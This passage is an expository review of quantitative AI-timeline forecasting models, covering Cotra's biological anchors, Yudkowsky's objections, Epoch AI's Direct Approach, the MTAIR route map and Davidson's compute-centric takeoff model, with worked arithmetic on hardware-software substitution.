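Suppose that in some year the probability is 0.9 under the lifetime anchor, 0.7 under short horizon, 0.4 under genome, 0.3 under medium horizon and zero under the other two. The forecast for that year is

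$$0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.20 \times 0.7 + 0.10 \times 0.4 + 0.30 \times 0.3 = 0.315$$

Cotra assigned a 10 per cent probability to even the evolution anchor being too low. She assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century in that case, so her forecast for 2100 cannot exceed 90 per cent.

She averages the anchors' probabilities rather than their compute requirements, which gives a very different answer. Averaging the requirements would give around $10^{40}$ FLOP, because the evolution anchor has a median of $10^{41}$, even though its weight is only 10 per cent. When she averages probabilities, the anchors with low requirements give some chance of success early on, while those with high requirements extend the forecast far into the future. The weights also avoid the independence problem of The Uncertain Future. The anchors are competing hypotheses about one quantity, the smallest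 amount of compute that would be enough, so at most one can be right and there is no overlap to subtract.

Software progress affects the anchors unequally. A tenfold gain in a given year has little effect under the lifetime anchor if its compute requirement is almost certainly affordable already, or under the evolution anchor if its requirement is still far too expensive. Most of the effect comes from anchors whose distributions lie near the affordable level, and the set of anchors in that position changes over time.

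In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave the original results as a roughly 15 per cent probability of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. *Biological Anchors*, a summary of the report, gives probabilities of 10 per cent by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute behind The Uncertain Future, attacked the method in his essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He accepted that AI arrives when the falling hardware requirement meets the rising supply of hardware. But he argued that to predict the requirement, a forecaster would need to know how fast our understanding of AI will grow and how much hardware AI needs at each level of understanding, and that nobody can graph either. He thought biology offers a single data point of little use, the hardware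 that evolution needed with methods very unlike ours.

Yudkowsky compared computation to energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because we know how differently brains and chips use electricity. He argued that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation misleads us only because we know less about how they use it.

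Another objection to treating software as a discount is that the old method may not work at any scale. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* quotes Yudkowsky's prediction that developers will not train brain-sized models by a form of gradient descent (the standard way of adjusting a network's parameters step by step) that is "algorithmically faster than today". If AI arrives in 2040, he expected it to come by a route that nobody in 2021 knew how to take. He also suspected that simply making the language models of the time bigger would stop improving them not far beyond the level of GPT-3. Algorithmic efficiency compares the compute requirements of two methods, so if the old method fails at every scale, it has no requirement to discount and no finite number can express the improvement.

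Cotra distinguished steady software improvements from breakthroughs that make an impossible training run feasible. Her model covers cases that need a breakthrough with the 10 per cent probability she gave to "none of these is enough". The yearly discount doesn't apply to that probability, so to include a breakthrough, a user has to lower the probability in later years and add the difference to the anchors.

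The simplest reply is to raise the rate of algorithmic progress. Suppose researchers discover a method in 2035 that cuts the requirement by a factor of a million. The model can match that drop by 2035 if the user makes the requirement halve every nine months from 2020 and raises the cap on total gains, which is 1,000-fold for the medium-horizon anchor. However, the modeled requirement would then have fallen 10,000-fold by 2030, five years before the discovery. The smooth curve would set the requirement too low until 2035, and the user would have to know the discovery date in advance to choose the rate. A better version would give each year a probability of a sudden drop, but a forecaster would have almost no data to estimate it.

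Karnofsky's reply, which did not depend on raising the parameter, was that the report gives a soft upper bound on how long AI will take. He argued that once a brute-force training run is affordable, someone will probably do it or find something cheaper, so a new paradigm can only bring the date forward. Cotra had written that her numbers would probably be too high for 2025, when data and testing might hold developers back, and too low for 2075, by which time someone would probably have found an entirely different path. The weak point of Karnofsky's argument is its assumption that the brute-force run would work, which Yudkowsky doubted. Karnofsky thought that something not far from the existing architecture would probably work.

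Yudkowsky also suspected that the parameters were loose enough to produce the familiar answer that AI is thirty years away. Karnofsky replied that people who had used the report gave median forecasts ranging from under 15 years to his own 40. This range shows that the model doesn't force a particular answer on its users, but also that it does little to constrain their forecasts.

### The Direct Approach

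Two years later, Epoch AI kept Cotra's calculation and replaced the anchors. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* (2023) estimates the requirement from scaling laws, formulas that predict how a language model's errors decrease as developers add parameters and training data. The formula it uses is

$$L = E + \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}}$$

$L$ is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, $N$ is the number of parameters, and $D$ is the amount of training data. $E$ is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because human writing is partly unpredictable.

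The remaining excess, $L - E$, measures how much evidence each token (a word or part of a word) gives an ideal judge that the model, rather than a human, wrote the text. As the excess shrinks, the judge needs more text to tell them apart. Epoch AI counts AI as transformative when its output is indistinguishable from an expert's over roughly the length of a scientific paper. Its 80 per cent interval for the required length is 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. The default assumption is that human judges typically need about 53 times as much text as an ideal judge, so a model that has to pass for human with a human judge over 5,300 tokens only has to fool an ideal judge for about 100. The modelers took the 53 from an internal poll and called it perhaps the most subjective of their parameters.

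Epoch AI expects developers to find ways to automate good reasoning that take less compute than imitating human text so closely, so it treats the result as a soft upper bound. To turn this bound into an estimate, the model moves each requirement two-sevenths of the way, on a logarithmic scale, towards $10^{25}$ FLOP, about the size of the largest training run in 2023. A requirement of $10^{32}$ FLOP becomes $10^{30}$. Epoch chose the fraction by judgement, and in this example it lowers the requirement by a factor of 100, as much as a century of algorithmic progress lowers Cotra's short-horizon anchor.

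The rest is Cotra's product in a slightly different form:

$$A_t \times I_t \times F_t > T$$

$T$ is the requirement with 2023 algorithms. Epoch AI multiplied the rate of algorithmic progress in computer vision by a factor for how well that progress carries over to transformative systems. At the median of this factor, the requirement halves every 10 to 14 months, depending on whether the baseline comes from the main text or the simulation's specification. This is about twice as fast as Cotra's fastest rate. The cap on algorithmic gains is also looser, with a median of about five orders of magnitude. With these defaults, Epoch AI obtained a median date of 2029 and a 57 per cent probability by 2030, though it warned that these results were extrapolations and not its overall view.

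The growth rates and limits are now probability distributions, and the model draws new values from them for each of its many simulated futures. This makes the forecast less dependent on any one guess. But the model draws the hardware and software rates independently, so a slowdown or stall in hardware still has no effect on the pace of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI contrasted its approach with models that explain the trends economically, such as Davidson's.

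### How the assumed rates turned out

By 2022, Cotra had shortened her median timeline to 2040. A forecasting tournament had meanwhile produced different values for some of her inputs, which *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares with hers. The median forecast among the tournament's superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, was that the price of compute would halve every 4.1 years, rather than every 2.5 years as Cotra had assumed. Early data on chip prices had already shown both forecasts to be wrong, though Cotra's was closer.

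*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's rates with estimates of what happened after 2020. It relies on John Crox's 2025 review of Davidson's model, which used inputs similar to Cotra's. Crox took his figures for actual progress from Epoch AI. Both forecasters were fairly close on spending and chip prices, but they expected algorithms to become 30 per cent more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200 per cent. At the expected rate, the compute needed for a given result would halve about every two years and eight months. At the actual rate, it halved in less than eight months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of this halving time for language models, ranging from six to eight months.

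Effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold that the forecasters expected. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the difference. Most of the rest is growth in physical compute from longer training runs, which neither forecaster included. The medium-horizon anchor requires $3 \times 10^{34}$ FLOP, about eleven and a half orders of magnitude more than the $10^{23}$ FLOP used to train GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020. Closing that gap would take 21 years at a steady 3.6-fold a year, but 11 years at 10.7-fold. Davidson's model gave a date of 2030 when Crox put in the new rates, but it also lets AI speed up research, so this isn't a clean test of Cotra's version.

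*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces the error to the use of AlexNet's performance as the benchmark. It considers matching that performance an easy task with few improvements left to find, while progress on harder tasks has been much faster. This explains most of the gap, and Cotra's decision to assume slower progress than Hernandez and Brown had measured explains the rest. If she had used their 16-month doubling time, efficiency would have grown by 68 per cent a year, which would have closed a little under a third of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

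Correcting the rate alone would not be enough, because Cotra also capped the total gain. She allowed a 100-fold gain over the whole century for the short-horizon anchor and a 1,000-fold gain for the medium-horizon anchor. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year from 2020, it reaches the first cap in a little over four years and the second in just over six. Either the caps were much too low, or some of the measured progress doesn't reduce the compute needed for a transformative system. Cotra was cautious because gains on benchmarks might not carry over to such a system, and she could still turn out to be partly right.

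The choice of anchors mattered less than their prominence in the report suggests. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that the combined requirement spans more than 20 factors of ten and that Cotra spent most of her time on it, leaving relatively little for prices, algorithms and spending. Yet according to the 2026 retrospective, keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the forecast. The choice also matters less when growth is faster. Each extra factor of ten in the requirement delays AI by about 1.8 years at the growth rate Cotra and Davidson expected, but by only about one year at the actual rate.

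The retrospective also quotes an earlier criticism by Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, who called the model overconfident because it gave algorithmic progress and chip prices single values instead of distributions that change over time. Using distributions would have given more weight to early dates, but it would not have shown whether software can make up for missing hardware. The years since 2020 don't show this either, because compute and algorithmic efficiency both grew quickly. Testing it would require a period in which chips stopped improving.

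## The MTAIR model (2021): weights over routes and forecasting methods

Cotra's anchors give different estimates of how much compute training will take, but they all assume that developers will train a neural network. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, or MTAIR, included that approach and six others in a map of the arguments about advanced AI. Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander led the project, which began at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, and the team described the model in a series of posts in 2021. According to its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), the map extends an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah of the main disagreements about catastrophic risk from AI.

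The timing part of the map forecasts when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive. HLMI means machines that can do, or quickly learn to do, almost all the economically relevant information processing that people do. Each box stands for an uncertain question, and an arrow between two boxes means that the answer to the first should change the probabilities in the second. The program Analytica can turn the map into a calculation by simulating many futures and sampling an answer to every question in each one. In 2021 the team was still planning how to collect experts' probabilities, so the posts explain how to calculate a date but do not settle on one.

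### Seven routes with separate requirements

The team generally assumes that a route succeeds once its hardware and software requirements are both met. Four of the team's five anchors for the hardware requirements come from Cotra, with small changes. The fifth extrapolates how the test scores of existing deep learning systems rise with compute.

| Route | Hardware requirement | Software requirement |
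|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary algorithms | Evolution anchor, lowered because engineers may work faster than nature | An environment that selects for general intelligence |
| Deep learning with ordinary advances | Weighted mix of the five anchors, lowered as algorithms improve | Enough training data of the right kind |
| Deep learning combined with hand-designed symbolic methods | The deep learning requirement, adjusted up or down | Workable symbolic methods |
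| Cognitive science | Lifetime anchor | An understanding of how the mind learns |
| Simulation of a whole brain | Depends on how much detail the simulation needs | Brain scanning, neuroscience and a model of the body |
| Neuromorphic AI (brain-like parts in a new arrangement) | Lifetime anchor | Neuroscience of the brain's low-level processes |
| Other methods | None specified | None specified |

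For the last row, the team considered a base rate. Researchers had come up with about six approaches in the 65 years since 1956, which suggests a roughly 9 per cent chance each year of a new one. Brain simulation also requires people to fund and allow it, and many find the idea disturbing and might refuse.

If $H_i$ is the year in which route $i$ has enough hardware and $S_i$ is the year in which it has the software, HLMI arrives in the year

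$$T = \min_i \, \max(H_i, S_i)$$

The model takes the maximum over the dates of each route's requirements, which acts as an "and", because a route is complete only when its last requirement is met. Any one route is enough, so the model combines the routes with an "or" by taking the minimum of their dates.

The routes share a single forecast of available compute, which is the budget of a leading project divided by the price of compute. The price falls until Moore's law ends, in an uncertain year. It then falls at a new rate, also uncertain, with some chance each year that progress stops. The budget starts from the cost of the most expensive AI project up to 2021. It may follow the steep recent trend for some years, and then it grows with the world economy. A race between companies would raise it to about the share of world output that technology firms spend on research and development, and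 a large government project would raise it to around 1 per cent of the richest country's GDP.

### Whether requirements fall

In the deep learning route, as in Cotra's model, better algorithms reduce the compute requirement. The same reduction applies to the route that adds symbolic methods, because the team derives its requirement from the deep learning one. The evolutionary route has enough hardware once available compute exceeds the evolution anchor, and better knowledge does not lower that anchor over time. The team describes the cognitive science and neuromorphic routes in the same way. Most of the map therefore uses fixed thresholds like those in The Uncertain Future.

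By default, algorithmic efficiency in the deep learning route depends on the date, as it does in Cotra's model. But the map also includes the question of whether hardware progress is the main driver of algorithmic progress. If the answer is yes, the model extrapolates algorithmic gains from growth in available compute instead of from time.

Suppose a forecaster expects compute to grow 100-fold and algorithmic efficiency to grow 10-fold over a decade, so that effective compute grows 1,000-fold. Chips then improve less than expected, and compute grows only 10-fold. If algorithmic progress depends only on time, efficiency still grows 10-fold and effective compute grows 100-fold. If it depends on compute, and the relation is a straight line on logarithmic axes, efficiency grows only by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, and effective compute grows about 32-fold. If compute did not grow at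 all, effective compute would still grow 10-fold under the first assumption but would not grow under the second.

Neither The Uncertain Future nor Cotra's model could represent this dependence. It makes a hardware shortfall delay HLMI more, because software falls behind too. MTAIR doesn't include the opposite response, in which a hardware shortfall leads to extra work on algorithms. A race to HLMI and help from earlier AI systems both speed up algorithmic progress in the model, but a shortage of chips triggers neither.

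### Substitution between routes

Even where each route has rigid thresholds, having several routes allows coarse substitution between hardware and software. Suppose the evolutionary route will have a suitable environment by 2040, but its compute will not be affordable until 2060. The cognitive science route needs much less compute, which will be affordable by 2030, but researchers will not understand the mind well enough until 2050. HLMI then arrives in 2050 through the cognitive science route.

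If faster progress in chips makes the evolutionary run affordable in 2045, HLMI arrives that year, five years before researchers understand enough for the other route. Extra hardware thus makes up for missing knowledge, although neither route allows this on its own. Making the run affordable in 2035 would bring HLMI forward only to 2040, because the environment isn't ready until then. Each route's indifference curve is an L, and taking the earliest route joins the Ls into a staircase. A map with hundreds of routes might come close to a smooth curve, but with seven routes the steps are large.

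The team knew that this was a simplification. In *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, a later post in the series, the model treats HLMI as limited by either hardware or software, whichever is ready last. According to a comment below the post, the two actually interact in complicated ways. Researchers using statistical methods can probably trade new breakthroughs against more compute, since each breakthrough reduces the need for brute-force computation.

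### Two opposite biases

Taking the earliest of several estimated dates tends to make a forecast too early, because the route that looks earliest is often one whose date the forecaster has underestimated. Taking the date of the last requirement to be met tends to make a forecast too late, because that date is often an overestimate. The MTAIR team pointed out both biases but corrected for neither because it was unsure which was larger.

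A simple case shows the rough size of these biases. Suppose every requirement on all seven routes will be met in 2050, and a forecaster's estimates of these dates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of ten years. For a single route with two requirements, the median forecast is between 2055 and 2056. For seven routes with one requirement each, it is about 2037. For seven routes with two requirements each, it is about 2045, so the bias towards early dates is stronger. With three or four requirements per route, the biases would roughly cancel.

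However, MTAIR's errors are correlated across routes. A forecaster who is too optimistic about chip prices will date the hardware too early on every route, and several routes depend on the same question about how hard it is to improve intelligence near the human level. These shared questions reduce the independence problem found in The Uncertain Future. They also weaken the bias towards early dates, since seven estimates with the same error behave much like one. If the routes shared all their errors, only the bias towards late dates would remain.

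A forecast built entirely from "and" steps has nothing to offset that bias. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied the probabilities of a series of necessary steps in software, hardware and politics. Their estimates for the steps ranged from 16 to 95 per cent, and the product was 0.4 per cent. They set a demanding standard: AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at or below the cost of human labour. They made each probability conditional on the earlier steps, so they did not assume that the steps were independent.

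The product of the probabilities is still very sensitive to a small error repeated at each step. Ten steps at 60 per cent each give 0.6 per cent, while ten steps at 75 per cent each give 5.6 per cent. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, a later piece of MTAIR work, also raises the concern that a longer chain is more likely to leave out alternative ways of reaching the same result. The paper is about catastrophe rather than timelines, but the concern applies to both.

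### Averaging the forecasting methods

The seven routes produce one estimate of when HLMI will arrive. The team also planned estimates that do not depend on how anyone would build it. One treats HLMI as an ambitious scientific project and asks how often such projects succeed. As an illustration, the team took nuclear energy and the internet as successes and a cure for cancer as a failure so far. That makes two successes in about 88 years of combined effort, or 2.3 per cent a year. The probability then declines as the years pass without success:

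$$P = \frac{1}{Y + m}$$

$Y$ is the number of years people have been trying, and $m$ is a constant that reflects the initial success rate. With $Y = 66$ in 2022 and $m = 44$, the probability for that year is 0.9 per cent. Another method extrapolates the rate at which machines have been taking over human work, or the progress of individual fields of AI, to the human level.

This method also depends on whether hardware is the main driver. If it is, the analogy counts doublings of compute instead of years, and the probability applies to each doubling. When compute stops growing, there are no more doublings, so the method gives HLMI no further chance of arriving. The team noted that a levelling off of compute would therefore imply a high probability of very long timelines.

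The model combines the forecasting methods linearly, with weights that depend on evidence from other technologies about which methods suit a case like this. In each simulated future, the program picks one method at random according to these weights, so over many runs the result is a weighted average of the methods' probabilities.

Averaging of this kind expresses uncertainty about which account is true. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to a hardware-led scenario, in which HLMI has a 30 per cent probability of arriving by 2040, and a software-led scenario, in which the probability is 50 per cent. The forecast is

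$$0.5 \times 0.30 + 0.5 \times 0.50 = 0.40$$

If the hardware-led scenario has a fixed hardware threshold, better algorithms cannot make up for missing compute in that scenario. Giving the software-led scenario a weight of 0.7 would raise the forecast to 44 per cent, but only because the forecaster had become more confident that the hardware-led scenario is false. The algorithms would be no better, and the hardware-led scenario would still require just as much compute.

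Weights should change when evidence favours one scenario over another. If 2040 passes without HLMI, the weight on the hardware-led scenario rises from 50 to about 58 per cent, because this outcome had a 70 per cent probability under that scenario and only 50 per cent under the other. The new weights do not measure how much software would replace a unit of hardware. To represent this trade-off, a forecaster has to build it into the scenarios, as Cotra built it into each of her anchors before averaging them.

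### Feedback

MTAIR's map is acyclic, so following its arrows never leads back to the starting point. The team acknowledged that such a model "doesn't handle feedback loops well" and gave examples of loops it leaves out. AI systems that fall short of HLMI might speed up economic growth, which would enlarge the budgets for building better ones. Spending on hardware might also lower its price, as manufacturers gain experience and produce on a larger scale, and lower prices might encourage more spending.

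The model also omits a loop that involves hardware and software together. It treats whether AI could set off explosive progress by improving software and whether it could do so by improving hardware as separate questions, so it would miss a case described in a comment below *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*. In that case, neither loop would sustain itself with the other input held fixed, but both together would. Better programs would design better chips, and the two would then produce the next generation of each more quickly.

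A modeler can represent feedback without a circular diagram by giving every quantity a separate value for each year, so that AI in 2030 affects the economy in 2031 and budgets in 2032. But this requires an equation for each step. Tom Davidson's later model for Open Philanthropy simulates the growth of effective compute this way.

### The case for weights

Such equations require more agreement about how AI progress works than MTAIR's team thought existed. In *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, the team separates disagreements about numbers from disagreements about structure, and argues that a decision maker should treat an unresolved debate as one more source of uncertainty. Two forecasters who differ over the growth rate of compute can use the same equation with different values. But if one thinks current methods will scale to HLMI and the other thinks they never will, a compromise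 value for the growth rate would represent neither view.

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* similarly argues for treating conflicting models as competing experts. It calls merging a detailed causal model with an argument from historical analogy "pretty much impossible" in any deep way, so users set the relative weights themselves. A user who assigns 3 to the detailed model and 1 to the analogies gives the detailed model 75 per cent of the total weight. If the two give probabilities of 4 and 20 per cent, the result is 8 per cent, and the user can easily see that equal weights would make it 12 per cent.

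MTAIR's transparency is an advantage over a single equation, where disagreements are hidden in the parameters. But choosing the weights is hard because the forecasting methods can all depend on the same compute forecast. If that forecast is wrong, agreement between the methods is weak evidence.

The same technique could represent doubt about whether software can substitute for hardware. A forecaster might give a weight of 0.6 to a model in which hardware has a fixed threshold and 0.4 to one in which only effective compute counts. If compute is a tenth of what is needed and algorithms are ten times better than needed, the first model gives a probability of zero and the second a probability of one. The combined forecast of 40 per cent is the probability that the software makes up for all of the missing hardware.

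## Davidson's takeoff model (2023): hardware and software as products of research

MTAIR's map could not represent AI systems that speed up the research behind better AI systems. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, written for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2023) built the Full Takeoff Model around that loop, and Epoch AI programmed it. The model keeps Cotra's condition that AI arrives once the largest training run has enough effective compute. But algorithms and chips no longer follow fixed curves, and instead improve faster when people and machines do more research on them.

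Davidson mainly wanted to know how long "takeoff" would last. He defined this as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that firms could make the change profitably within a year. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can perform every cognitive task as well as a human professional. Davidson's best guess was that training AGI would take $10^{36}$ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and that training AI able to do 20 per cent of the tasks would take $10^{32}$ FLOP.

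The two differ by a factor of 10,000, which is how much effective compute has to grow during takeoff. Davidson had only weak evidence for the size of this gap. Comparing the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 suggested about five orders of magnitude, while the relation between brain size and IQ in humans suggested about two. He settled on four and thought anything from one to eight was plausible.

### Growth from research

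Davidson fitted the same kind of rule to the history of chips and of algorithms. Each doubling of all the money ever spent on chip research gives about five doublings of the FLOP that a dollar buys. Each doubling of cumulative spending on software research gives about 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency. As growth equations, the two rules are

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = r_A\, A^{-1/r_A}\, R_A^{\lambda}, \qquad \frac{\dot F}{F} = r_F\, F^{-1/r_F}\, R_F^{\lambda}$$

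$A$ is software efficiency and $F$ is FLOP per dollar, both equal to 1 at the start. $\dot A/A$ and $\dot F/F$ are their growth rates. $R_A$ and $R_F$ are the research done per year, as a fraction of all the research done before the start. The returns to research are $r_A = 1.25$ and $r_F = 5$. The exponent $\lambda$ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel make each other less productive, but it is 1 in the examples here.

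The negative exponents make progress harder as it accumulates. Each doubling of software efficiency takes about 74 per cent more research than the last, and each doubling of chip price-performance takes about 15 per cent more. If research stayed constant, both growth rates would fall towards zero. Economists call such models semi-endogenous because growth comes from research inside the model but continues at a steady rate only if research keeps growing.

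Davidson therefore had to forecast research spending. He assumed that investors "wake up" to AI's potential once it can automate about 6 per cent of tasks, although a footnote gives 3 per cent. After that, cumulative software research grows by 25 per cent a year, so efficiency grows by 25 × 1.25 = 31 per cent and doubles every 2.2 years. (These are continuous growth rates, so 31 per cent means a factor of $e^{0.31}$, or about 1.37, over a year.)

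Hardware responds more slowly, because new spending is small compared with what firms have already spent. If growth in annual chip research spending rises from 5 to 17 per cent a year, it takes about eight years for cumulative spending to grow at 10 per cent a year. FLOP per dollar doubles only about every three years at first, and faster later.

### One simulated year

In each time step, the model calculates the effective compute of the largest training run, determines which tasks AI can now do, and updates research accordingly. For example, a year might begin with a training run of $10^{32}$ effective FLOP, which lets AI do 20 per cent of tasks and, as a simplifying assumption, the same share of research tasks.

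The year starts with a rise in the world's spending on AI chips, which grows by 22 per cent a year and doubles every three years. The largest run can also take a bigger share of those chips, but in this example its share has already reached the limit.

Human researchers alone would increase cumulative software research by 25 per cent and cumulative chip research by 5 per cent. In Davidson's model, automating a fifth of the tasks multiplies this added research by between 1.25 and 1.95, depending on how many copies of the AI are running. If the factor is 1.5, cumulative research grows by 37.5 per cent for software and 7.5 per cent for chips.

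Multiplying by the returns gives growth of 47 per cent in software efficiency and 37.5 per cent in FLOP per dollar. Over the year these are factors of 1.60 and 1.45, and spending adds a factor of 1.25:

$$1.60 \times 1.45 \times 1.25 \approx 2.9$$

Effective compute nearly triples, whereas with human researchers alone it would have grown by a factor of 2.2. If the share of tasks that AI can do rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, each tenfold increase adds 20 percentage points, so the share rises from 20 to about 29 per cent. AI then multiplies the next year's research by between 1.4 and 2.8. In the full model, automation also makes the economy grow faster, which increases spending on training.

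### Where substitution enters

The model's first assumption about substitution is that software efficiency, FLOP per dollar and dollars are multiplied together, which implies an elasticity of substitution of 1, as in Cotra's model.

The second concerns tasks within research. When AI takes over some tasks, human researchers can concentrate on the rest, but the rest may still hold everything up. Davidson represents this with a CES function in which the inputs are the outputs of different tasks. If AI automates a share $x$ of the tasks, research increases by a factor between

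$$\frac{1}{1-x} \quad \text{and} \quad \left(\frac{1}{1-x}\right)^{1 + 1/(-\rho)}$$

The lower value applies when AI does each automated task only as well as people did and those people move to the remaining tasks. The upper value applies when AI labour for the automated tasks is unlimited. Davidson's best guess for $\rho$ was −0.5, which makes the elasticity two-thirds and the exponent 3. Automating half the tasks then multiplies research by between 2 and 8, however many AI systems are running. The upper limit would be 4 with $\rho = -1$ and 64 with $\rho = -0.2$.

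The third assumption is that labour, whether human or AI, cannot fully replace equipment. Hardware research needs physical capital, and software research needs compute for experiments. Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited AGIs with no additional capital could speed up hardware research about 100-fold, compared with a sixfold increase for the economy as a whole. Software research has a similar limit if experimental compute is fixed. His evidence for these bottlenecks was indirect, and later studies have tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute directly.

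The model treats compute as replaceable in training but only partly so in research. This bottleneck limits how much research can be done each year, so algorithms would still improve once research reached the limit, but by a smaller percentage each year.

Developers can also use hardware to run a model for longer instead of training a larger one. OpenAI found that generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and picking the best improved results as much as using a model 30 times larger. On Davidson's figures, the hardware available when AGI is first trained could run about 10 trillion copies of it. Developers might therefore automate everything earlier by running a weaker system for longer, which could make the required training run 10 to 1,000 times smaller. Including this trade-off made his best-guess date about five years earlier.

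### How long takeoff lasts

| Version of the calculation | Takeoff time |
|---|---|
| Human research only, simple growth rates | 8 years |
| The same with a gap of two factors of ten instead of four | 2–3 years |
| Human research only, with further bottlenecks | 12 years |
| Full model with best-guess values | 5 years |
| Median of 10,000 runs with randomly chosen values | 3 years |
| The same, but with a median AGI requirement of $10^{31}$ FLOP | 1.7 years |

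The smaller gap matters so much in the second row because developers can quickly cross about one factor of ten by using a larger share of the world's chips for one training run. That covers half of a gap of two factors of ten, but only a quarter of a gap of four.

In Davidson's model, AI automation shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5. A simple calculation in the Open Philanthropy report gives the same result. In this calculation, the distance left to full automation shrinks from 1 to 0. Without help from AI, progress has a constant speed of 1, so the last 80 per cent of the distance takes 0.8 units of time. With help from AI, the speed is 1 divided by the distance left, because AI helps more as people have less left to do. The last 80 per cent then takes $0.8^2/2 = 0.32$ units, which is shorter by a factor of 2.5.

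When Davidson varied one parameter at a time, the AGI training requirement had the largest effect on the length of takeoff, followed by the gap. The penalty for parallel research and the returns to software research came third and fourth. The parameter for how far unautomated tasks hold up research came sixth, and the compute bottleneck in software research was not among the seven he listed. This ranking depends on the ranges he tried. The compute bottleneck would presumably matter more if hardware stopped improving.

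Linking the growth rates also makes the arrival date less sensitive to the training requirement. Davidson compared his dates with Cotra's for three requirements:

| AGI requirement (FLOP) | Gap (factors of ten) | Cotra's method | Davidson's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{33}$ | 3 | 2043 | 2038 |
| $10^{36}$ | 4 | 2050 | 2044 |
| $10^{39}$ | 6 | 2062 | 2050 |

Raising the requirement a millionfold delays AI by 19 years with Cotra's method but only 12 years in Davidson's model, partly because he assumed a wider gap for higher requirements. If AGI needs $10^{36}$ FLOP either way, a wider gap makes takeoff longer but also makes it end sooner, because AI can do a fifth of the tasks earlier and so starts helping with research earlier.

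Davidson followed Cotra in assuming that algorithmic efficiency would double every 2.5 years, which proved much too slow. He had estimated that assuming faster progress would move the forecast for AGI two to five years earlier.

### Freezing hardware research

Suppose all chip research stops at the start of the year traced above, while developers keep buying more of the existing chips. FLOP per dollar then stays at 1. The table shows how much each factor grows over the year, with and without AI doing 20 per cent of research tasks.

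| | Software | FLOP per dollar | Spending | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human research only | 1.37 | 1.28 | 1.25 | 2.2 |
| Human research only, chips frozen | 1.37 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.7 |
| With AI | 1.60 | 1.45 | 1.25 | 2.9 |
| With AI, chips frozen | 1.60 | 1 | 1.25 | 2.0 |

How much of the lost chip progress software makes up depends on the baseline. Extending the human-only trends gives 2.2-fold growth in effective compute. With chips frozen and AI automating part of software research, effective compute doubles. Against this baseline, the extra software progress makes up about 62 per cent of the lost chip progress on a logarithmic scale.

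But that extra progress would have happened without the freeze. Compared with the model's own forecast of 2.9, software makes up none of the loss, and from the second year it makes the loss worse. AI can do only 26 per cent of tasks instead of 29, so its boost to software research is 4 to 12 per cent smaller. Each dollar also buys 31 per cent less compute than it would have, leaving fewer AI researchers and experiments.

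Software could replace the missing chip progress if people moved into software research. To keep effective compute growing 2.9-fold, software efficiency would have to grow by about 84 per cent, which requires 1.8 times as much software research that year. If parallel work is wasteful, for example with $\lambda$ at 0.7, it would take 2.3 times as much. This shift never happens in the model, because Davidson set the growth rate of human research in each field in advance. He acknowledged that he had not modeled the incentives to invest and called his assumptions about them "hacky".

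With human research alone, his simple growth rates take about eight years to cross the gap. Without better chips, they would take about 13.

A stricter freeze would also stop developers from buying more chips. Software progress could then feed only on itself. Once AI does all software research, the amount of research is proportional to the number of AI researchers that the fixed hardware can run, and therefore to $A$. The growth equation becomes

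$$\frac{\dot A}{A} \propto A^{1 - 1/r_A}$$

With returns of 1.25, the exponent is 0.2, and each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 15 per cent. Growth would slow if returns were below 1. Davidson put the probability of such acceleration on roughly fixed hardware at about 65 per cent and expected it to be temporary. The equation leaves out experiments, which also need compute. If better algorithms don't let researchers run more useful experiments on the same machines, research eventually stops growing and progress slows.

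### Two later models

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) replaces Davidson's spending forecasts with a planner who chooses investment to give people the most valuable stream of consumption over time. The planner divides money between chips, chip research, software research and the rest of the economy. If chip research became useless, the planner would have a reason to spend that money elsewhere, including on software, which Davidson's model doesn't allow for. However, competing companies behave very differently from a single planner with perfect foresight. One optional addition makes investors unsure how much compute automation needs, and another makes them ignore some of the benefits of research to others.

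*GATE* uses total research spending as its only research input, so it has no elasticity of substitution between researchers and experimental compute. Users who expect researchers to be a bottleneck can lower the exponent on spending, but this weakens the effect of all research spending, including spending on compute.

Hardware and software also improve the stock of effective compute in different ways. If $E$ is the stock of effective compute and $N$ is annual spending on new chips,

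$$\dot E = E\,\frac{\dot A}{A} - \delta E + N F A$$

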